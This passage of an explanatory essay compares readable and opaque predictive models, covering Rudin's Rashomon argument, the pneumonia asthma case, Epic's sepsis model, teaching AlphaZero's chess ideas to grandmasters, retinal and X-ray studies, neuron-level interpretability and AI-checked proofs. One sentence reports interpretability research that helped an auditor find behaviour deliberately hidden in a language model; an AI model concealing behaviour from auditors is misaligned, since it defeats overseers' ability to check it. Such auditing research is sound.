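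A defendant can quickly find faults in these rules. They predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three earlier offences. COMPAS may treat some people just as oddly, but outsiders can't check. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. Its tie with the rules therefore shows that secrecy didn't improve accuracy in Broward County, while the evidence that complexity didn't improve it either comes from the rules' tie with the random forest.

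### Why a readable model may be among the good ones

The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models predict about equally well. Breiman used it to argue against statisticians who drew conclusions about nature from a single model. Rudin uses it to argue for simple models, because among so many models, one is probably short enough to read.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set exactly. A model f belongs to it if

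L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

Here L is the share of training cases that a model gets wrong, f̂ is the model with the fewest errors, and θ is a chosen tolerance. If the best model gets 30% wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model of that kind that gets at most 31% wrong.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), an earlier paper, gives assumptions under which the set of good models must include some simple ones. The key assumption is that every complicated model has a simple neighbour that gives nearly the same answers. A large enough set must then contain several simple models, but a small set could easily contain none, because the nearest simple models may fall outside it.

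Random noise in outcomes, such as whether a discharged patient slips on an icy step, makes the region larger. Suppose one model gets 10% of cases wrong and another 14%, and chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes. The error rates become 26% and 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and both models now fall within a tolerance of 3 points. Noise also makes the error rates harder to measure. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error of the first model's error rate rises from about 0.9 points to 1.4.

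Semenova and colleagues describe how a careful analyst switches to a simpler kind of model when her complicated one does much better on the training data than on new cases. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are close to the best, a pattern they found in 19 datasets and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions. Their argument makes a good readable model likely for noisy data, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular hospital.

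An intelligible model is much less likely to match a complex one when outcomes contain little noise and follow a complicated rule. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that huge networks dominate image recognition and language. A photograph of a chair always has the same correct label, which a network can learn. Protein structure seems similar, since a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and nobody has a one-page formula that can do what AlphaFold 2 does.

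Even for images, Rudin hopes to make part of the reasoning visible. One network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. A birdwatcher can see which heads the network matched, but not why it counted them as similar.

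### Equally accurate, with different stories

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 contest for which the credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants. Entrants had to build a black-box model and then explain it. The organisers did not expect a readable model to compete.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.757 |
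| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The additive model sorts the applicant's facts into groups, scores each group and combines the scores. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than the variation between test groups, so the table shows that the network had no advantage, but not that the additive model is best. A single decision tree with seven endpoints was also right about 72% of the time.

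Breiman gave trees a B for prediction, based on the trees his own 1984 program could find. Rudin and colleagues report that this program rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, while newer programs can find a good tree in seconds.

The FICO models also show a problem with trying to learn about borrowers from a single model. The researchers used Breiman's shuffling test to see what each model relied on. For logistic regression, the most important of three facts was how much of their available credit applicants were already using, and shuffling it raised the loss by 23%. Shuffling it made no difference to the additive model, which relied more on recent credit enquiries. Two loan officers who each trained on a different readable model would learn different lessons about borrowers but predict defaults equally well.

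Rudin and colleagues propose studying the whole set. One program lists every good small decision tree for a dataset, and for the Florida rearrest data researchers displayed the best 1,365. Experts can then discard the trees that contradict what they know, or check whether a fact matters in all of them. This lets experts use their professional knowledge, but it depends on their already having it.

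Reading a single model correctly is also harder than it looks. *No silver bullet* argues that people often can't tell by inspection which conditions in a decision tree or rule list were needed for a prediction. The 74-year-old man with heart failure scored seven points, and the threshold for a home visit was six. His eleven medicines added one point, so he would have got the visit without them, and a nurse who cites them is giving a redundant reason. She can work that out herself when the score has five items, but with a deep tree she would need a computer, which could do it quickly.

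### A model made of graphs

Between a five-item score and a network lies the generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability. The function g converts that probability into a number of any size, usually the logarithm of the odds. β0 is a baseline. Each fj turns one fact, such as age, into an amount of risk, and each fjk does the same for a pair of facts.

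Logistic regression is the special case in which every fj is a straight line and there are no pairs. In this model, a curve can take any shape the data support, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. A term for one fact can be drawn as a curve, and a term for two facts as a coloured map with one fact on each axis. Because the model only adds these terms up, a doctor can read any graph without knowing the rest of the patient's record. A term that combined ten facts could not be drawn this way, so the formula allows at most two per term.

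In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. A baseline score of −2.197 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another 1, which raises it to at least about 30%.

The program first fitted a graph for each of 46 facts. It then searched all 1,035 possible pairs for patterns the graphs had missed and kept ten.

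| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, single facts only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat the opaque models on both tasks. But the readmission model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and a doctor who spent a minute on each term's graph would need 74 hours to read it. Caruana and colleagues instead show the doctor the few terms that matter most for the current patient. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these terms are a faithful extract from the model, but nobody reads the model in full.

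### The patients with asthma

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project that aimed to send low-risk patients home and admit the rest. Neural networks predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals had used a model that relied on this pattern to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

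The team assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair a network for asthma but couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they got extra care. The team chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the sign of the asthma weight or set it to zero.

Two decades later, the additive model found the asthma pattern again and showed it as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. It also made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective, probably for the same reason. The original team had missed those two problems, even though it had readable models too. People noticed the asthma rule because doctors know asthma is dangerous in someone with pneumonia, so a false pattern that sounds plausible could stay in a readable model for years.

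An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the mistake. Patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care, so the asthma term made the predictions more accurate. Removing it would probably have lowered the AUC slightly while making the model safer. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a model only by its record on past cases. The trial against standard care that London proposes might have revealed the danger, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home.

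Defenders of opaque models can answer that an engineer could take each patient's record, change "no asthma" to "asthma", and see whether the network's estimate fell. Checking all 46 facts this way would not take long. But this method would miss patterns that appear only when several facts change together, and someone would still have to recognise which results were absurd.

The case shows that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the false patterns that doctors looked at and accepted, or the true ones they might delete because they seemed strange. Readers do miss errors. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula were often worse at correcting its mistake about bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues also didn't test whether patients did better under the edited model.

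### What the newest opaque models add

Rudin's 2025 paper argues that neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The strongest challenge to this claim comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks built for tables of data. The best known is TabPFN, which its developers train on millions of artificial datasets. A hospital can then give it past patients' records and outcomes, plus a new patient's record, and it predicts the new patient's outcome in one pass without further training. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the first version could handle 1,000 past cases and version 2.5 can handle 50,000.

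The developers' report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), finds that their model beats carefully tuned boosted trees and matches a combination of many models tuned for four hours. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual gain over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, averaged 0.828. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.010 to 0.047.

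That is a small but real advantage on average. Three points of accuracy would mean 30 more correct predictions per 1,000 patients. The results for medical data are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares a newer version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost on eight health datasets:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 | +0.014 |
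| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 | +0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 | +0.007 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 | −0.002 |
| MIMIC (hospital records) | 0.819 | 0.792 | −0.027 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 | −0.033 |
| CTG (fetal heart traces) | 0.997 | 0.998 | +0.001 |
| Thyroid disease | 1.000 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

TabPFN-3 leads on diabetes and heart disease by less than the variation between runs. It loses on MIMIC and eICU by well more than that variation, and those two sets of records are the closest to what a hospital would use to predict readmission.

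These figures compare two opaque methods, since nobody can read hundreds of boosted trees either. To estimate how much performance a readable model loses, one has to add the gap between boosted trees and readable models, which was about zero for the FICO loans, pneumonia deaths and readmissions. A well-made additive model therefore seems to lose between nothing and a few points. That estimate combines results from different datasets, so a hospital should test both kinds of model on its own patients before relying on the estimate. It should also use a modern readable method, because plain logistic regression trailed boosted trees by three points on readmission.

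Choosing an intelligible model may sacrifice more accuracy when an opaque model can use information that doesn't fit in a table. NYUTron's large lead over a model with LACE's four inputs came from using doctors' notes. Readmission is a noisy outcome, the kind Rudin's argument covers, but the notes are language, where she concedes that neural networks do better.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes the opposing view that readable models can't adequately handle many interesting problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if opaque. Rudin's evidence doesn't contradict this where the opaque model is clearly better, but a readable model that performs equally well would also meet Watson's requirement.

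### The sepsis alarm

Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

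The model was a penalised logistic regression, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, though people sometimes cite this case as a failure of black-box AI. It added up weighted facts much as the points score does, with a penalty during fitting to keep the weights small. Epic could have published it as a table, so its complexity didn't hide how it worked.

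Because the model's weights were secret, doctors couldn't check whether any input recorded something they do only after they already suspect sepsis, in which case the alarm would add nothing to what they knew. But the weights alone wouldn't have shown the model's AUC. The Michigan team found the weakness by comparing the model's scores with what happened to patients, and any hospital with the model and its own records could have done the same. The weakness lasted mainly because hospitals adopted the model without testing it.

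Part of the gap also came from a disagreement about what to predict. One of the researchers accepts in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis cases using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2 in four health systems, although the model still raised many false alarms. The AUC depends heavily on which scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got 0.86 with the common method, which takes each patient's highest score before sepsis began. They got 0.62 when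 they counted every score the model produced, which is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences. Counted this way, only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

One bad result can't show that secret models usually perform worse than reported. Epic's model for unplanned readmission, for example, had an average AUC of 0.70 in outside tests, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site.

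Rudin has proposed banning black boxes, including secret ones, from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do the same job. Either rule would have caused problems for the makers of COMPAS. But if Epic had supplied its own figures for the sepsis model, neither rule would have been enough, because its billing codes would have made the model look good. The rule would also need to specify who tests the model and on whose patients.

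## Attempts to turn what a network has learned into human knowledge

In fields such as chess and protein structure, readable models can't match the accuracy of networks, and few people would give that accuracy up. Researchers can instead keep the network and try to extract what it has learned. A test of whether this works is whether people can afterwards do or explain something they couldn't before. This is close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion, except that researchers may do the teaching instead of the program.

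### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. One late layer of the network describes each position with 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which is a list of weights, one for each number. The weighted sum of a position's numbers would then measure how strongly the position shows the idea.

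For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for weights v that satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's description of the position in the preferred line and z⁻ its description in a rejected one. They then chose the solution with the smallest total weight, which sets most of the weights to zero.

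Suppose the layer had only three numbers, (4, 1, 7) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 9) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) fit because they score the preferred line higher, 4 against 2. The weights (0, 0, −1) fit just as well, with −7 against −9. More comparisons rule out some sets of weights, but with 16,384 numbers, a set can easily fit one position by accident.

The method recovered ideas that people already had names for. Directions learned from labelled examples held up in 99% of new comparisons when the concept was which pieces were on the board, and in 92% when it was a standard strategic theme. When the researchers strengthened a theme's direction inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions when it plays.

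To remove accidental directions, the researchers tried to teach each idea to an older version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each direction more accurately than patterns from human games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

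The second filter is a rough guide to novelty. It compares the positions that arise in games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could pass the filter.

### What four grandmasters learned

The pupils were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They solved the puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles. The ideas had no names, so the grandmasters had to work out what the puzzles for each idea had in common.

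The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If every puzzle were an independent trial, a gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. But the first grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven additional correct answers. The other three improved from 13 out of 40 to 19, which could easily be luck.

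The main text describes no control group, which is a bigger problem than the small sample. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. They may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to favour space over material, and nothing about the particular ideas. When Schut and colleagues taught the older network, they controlled for this last possibility by training a copy on random AlphaZero positions. They could have given some grandmasters random positions too.

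The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster could explain why the detour was clever and how White could use the weakness. On new puzzles for the same idea, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

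Players did not learn another idea, which involved playing for space while a pawn down, with less concern than usual for the king's safety. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later one. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which the scoring counted as wrong.

The study makes it plausible that the best players can learn concepts extracted from a network, but it can't show that the extraction was necessary. Professional Go players improved by studying a program's moves, without anyone extracting concepts for them.

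Chess also suits this kind of teaching. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt in which the reporter Grace Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A scientist also has to explain a method to colleagues, so recognising the right answer wouldn't be enough.

### Telling sex from a retina

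Eye doctors came closer to that standard. As Holm noted, a network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported an AUC of 0.97 for this task in 2018. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached 0.93 with their own network. The network did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that the fovea matters to the prediction.

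Attempts to find the reason by examining the network itself had failed. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that even heat maps could not identify the features responsible.

In a 2023 paper, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Parsa Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of retinas. They looked at visualisations of what influenced the network and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. They then measured those differences themselves in a separate set of photographs. The measurements supported nine of the guesses, and a test of those nine on another new set supported five. In the men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer overall, had more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer part of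 the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

If none of the nine had been true, fewer than one on average would have passed a 5% significance threshold. This result would hold even if the heat maps misrepresented the network, because the researchers used them only to generate guesses. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is therefore much weaker here than on a hospital ward, where a nurse acts on the explanation itself.

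Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance or non-experts. Afterwards, they did much better. They had gained an ability their profession lacked, and they could say what they were looking for.

They had not necessarily learned everything the network had. If the five features were unrelated to one another and each differed between the sexes by half a standard deviation, someone who combined them perfectly would reach an AUC of about 0.79, well short of 0.97. The real AUC for differences of that size would probably be lower, because three of the features describe the same system of vessels. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of people on the Japanese island of Kumejima, calls the features behind the network's prediction elusive.

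The study is valuable because its procedure could also work for a disease, not because clinics need to guess a patient's sex from a photograph, which they already have on record. The procedure is slow, because people have to think of hypotheses, test them on new data and teach the ones the data support.

### Race in an X-ray

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a similar surprise in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists could not. The researchers tested obvious explanations, but body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases did so with an AUC of 0.61. The networks still did well after the researchers filtered much of the fine or coarse detail out of the images.

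In 2024, William Lotter partly explained how networks predict race from X-rays. The way hospitals take and process the images affected the predictions, partly because these methods differed between racial groups in the records. Correcting for these differences narrowed the gap between patient groups in how often diagnostic models missed disease, and it didn't require knowing any patient's race.

A search for anatomical differences, like the one Delavari and colleagues made in the retina, would have missed this. Race is a social category, and the network had partly picked up a fact about hospitals. People who build diagnostic models can use Lotter's result to make them fairer, though there is no good reason to train radiologists to recognise race from an X-ray. Lotter cautioned that many other factors probably contribute, so the explanation is incomplete.

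In both cases, the researchers began with a question whose answer they could check, because they knew each patient's sex or recorded race. Finding out what a network has learned is harder when nobody knows what to ask.

### Reading the parts of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn what a network has learned into human knowledge by working out what its internal parts compute. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for this work, describes two kinds of part: features, which represent concepts, and circuits, which combine features into a procedure. To test a guess that a feature represents Paris, a researcher might switch it off and check whether the model still gives the correct location of the Eiffel Tower.

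Early researchers who looked for features in a network's individual units, or neurons, found many that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads concepts over several neurons. With two neurons, for example, it could represent cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and prices as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron would then respond to both cats and prices, so its response alone would not show which one was present.

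Researchers trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of a network's neurons as a combination of a few features from a long list. These features were easier to read than individual neurons, but the second model could also be wrong. Common summary scores often fail to show whether a feature reflects something the network learned or would have appeared in a network with random weights.

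In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this detour was unnecessary. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons that looked like mixtures had often started with one idea that then broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

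These numbers depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict reader could count that as three jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

Other researchers have found support for a return to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as compact a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders do. In November, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron, for example, was active for a question about password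 cracking and another about the Bible, but in both cases it added the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The test used random text, most of it unrelated to any given neuron, so a vague description could do well. They also silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

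The remaining 7.8% still comes to 320 neurons in each layer for every token (a word or part of one). In a model with 40 such layers, that makes 12,800 neurons per token, which would take about three and a half hours to read at one second each. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A network could therefore be impossible to follow as a whole even if every part had a clear label.

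It is also hard to learn anything new from these labels, because people and language models describe neurons in existing words. A neuron for the *Titanic* is easy to recognise because everyone knows about the ship. A neuron that tracked something no human had noticed might end up among the unexplained few per cent, or receive a familiar label that nearly fits. The recent results show that people can interpret much of a language model, but mostly in areas where they had little to learn.

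Interpretability researchers have gained some new abilities. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. But testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field's founders hoped for more, including being able to anticipate problems in models not yet built.

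### Looking for new science

Networks trained on scientific data are a better place to look for new knowledge. In January 2026 Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a lead from a network that detects Alzheimer's disease using DNA fragments in blood. The network relied heavily on fragment length, which the companies presented as a new class of marker for the disease. Laboratories can measure fragment length without the network, so other researchers can test the claim on their own patients. Until they have done so in large groups, the claim is unconfirmed, like one of Delavari's guesses before the final test.

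Physicists have tried to go further and recover whole equations. One method, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that reproduces what a network computes. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on about thirty years of the motions of the planets, moons and Sun, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. The law was already known, so the result shows that the method can work, but physicists learned nothing new from it. Miles Cranmer, a member of the team, now wants to apply such techniques to large general models trained on scientific data, according to Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy.

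Some neuroscientists doubt that this order of work makes sense. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that a researcher who fits an opaque model to the brain then has two things she can't understand, the brain and the model.

### Having AI write the model

AI can also write a readable model in the first place. A mechanistic model is a set of equations in which each part stands for something in the world. The simplest one for a drug leaving the blood is

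C(t) = C₀ × e^(−kt)

where C₀ is the starting concentration, t is the time in hours and k is the rate at which the body removes the drug. If k is 0.1155, the concentration halves every six hours, so 80 units fall to 20 in twelve hours. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove this drug can work out what happens to a patient whose kidneys function half as well. The value of k halves, and after twelve hours 40 units remain. A network trained only on people with healthy kidneys might predict their levels just as accurately and be no help with this patient.

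Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026) presents work of this kind by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, who received support from the company's science programme. It covers how AI can help constrain models with data, build them and interpret them. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), a paper from Macke's laboratory, a language model proposes candidate models as computer code, and a statistical procedure keeps and refines those that explain the data best. The language model remains opaque, but this matters less because scientists can read and test the code it writes, as with the soybean rules.

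Readable code can still be wrong about the mechanism. Researchers who used language models to search for models of neural activity found that some candidates predicted well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The search recovered the real mechanism more reliably when the researchers built in what they knew about the circuit's structure. Another essay in The Transmitter compares the situation to astronomy in the 1860s, when unexplained lines in the Sun's spectrum led to the discovery of helium and also to "coronium", an element that physicists took decades to rule out. An AI that proposes hundreds of models a day will produce both real discoveries and false ones, and many of the models will fit the data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

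Scientists who didn't build a model also have to learn how it works. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had readable code written for them often learned less than those who wrote their own.

### From a specialist to a ward

Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that a unit in the hospital's readmission network responds to patients who were fit to leave but had to wait for help at home. She has learned something about the network, but the nurses know no more than before.

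To turn her finding into professional knowledge, someone would first have to restate it as a claim about patients, for example that those who waited return less often than others who stayed as long. An analyst would then check the claim in records the network had never seen. The last step would be to teach the nurses to look for such delays and test them without the network to see whether they judged new patients better. Delavari and colleagues carried out all these steps for the retina. Schut and colleagues taught people and tested them, but skipped the independent check because they judged answers by AlphaZero's own choices. Most research on the neurons of language models stops after the first step.

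Researchers may also be handing that step to AI agents. Tigges and colleagues used agents to experiment on neurons and write the descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used one to help choose neurons for their tests. Agents make it feasible to label millions of neurons, but labels that one program writes and another checks add to what people know only if someone reads them.

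## Surveys and testimony from mathematicians and physicists

Mathematicians can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4². One proof shows that this holds for n = 1, and that if it holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². Another uses a square of dots, to which each new odd number adds an L-shaped border, making the next larger square. Both proofs are correct, but many people find that only the second explains why the sums are squares.

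Computers can now check extremely long proofs. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to complete a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof took about six weeks to produce, has about 17 million lines, and that people had not yet had time to understand it. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

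Like the hospital's network, the Lean proof is too long to read, but it consists entirely of reasons that anyone can inspect, while the network's weights contain none. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on a track record, so the reliabilist's worries about changing conditions don't apply. People lack only an account of the proof short enough to use in their own reasoning.

### What Thurston thought mathematicians produce

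In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, and that accumulating proven theorems is not the goal. He discussed the controversy that followed when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought it had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true.

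Thurston also thought that mathematicians keep most of their understanding in their heads and conversations. A specialist can often explain a new theorem to a colleague in minutes, using gestures and sketches. The same proof takes an hour in a lecture, and in print it fills 15 or 20 pages that even specialists need hours or days to read. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a slope, a speed and the best straight-line approximation, and warned that the differences fade when people translate them into formal definitions. A Lean proof is formal throughout, so it may preserve very little of this understanding.

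Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of splitting a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He blamed its decline on his papers, which were hard for newcomers to follow, and on his assumption that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for theorems. By 1994 he believed that few people understood foliations as well as mathematicians had at the field's height.

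Thurston's account supports Zittrain's fear that people who have the answers stop looking for explanations, though here the answers came from a human author's published proofs. But it is his own recollection, with no figures for how many people left or why. For his next subject, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them.

Thurston was also defending himself, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics because he never fully published one of his main proofs. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his essay but objected that he had steered away from reliability and the goal of a written proof. One of Thurston's examples supports their objection. He noted how quickly experts believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on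 the strength of its main ideas, but the proof had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor later repaired.

Lean can now supply the reliability that Jaffe and Quinn wanted, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should pay people to understand the results. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Tarik Aougab (2026) describes the view that only producing truths matters, so society should fund whatever produces them best, whether a person, a computer or a plank of wood. Aougab replies that mathematics is by definition a human practice. Many mathematicians would agree, but defining mathematics that way doesn't give a funding body a reason to pay for the human practice.

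### How quickly experts caught up with one AI proof

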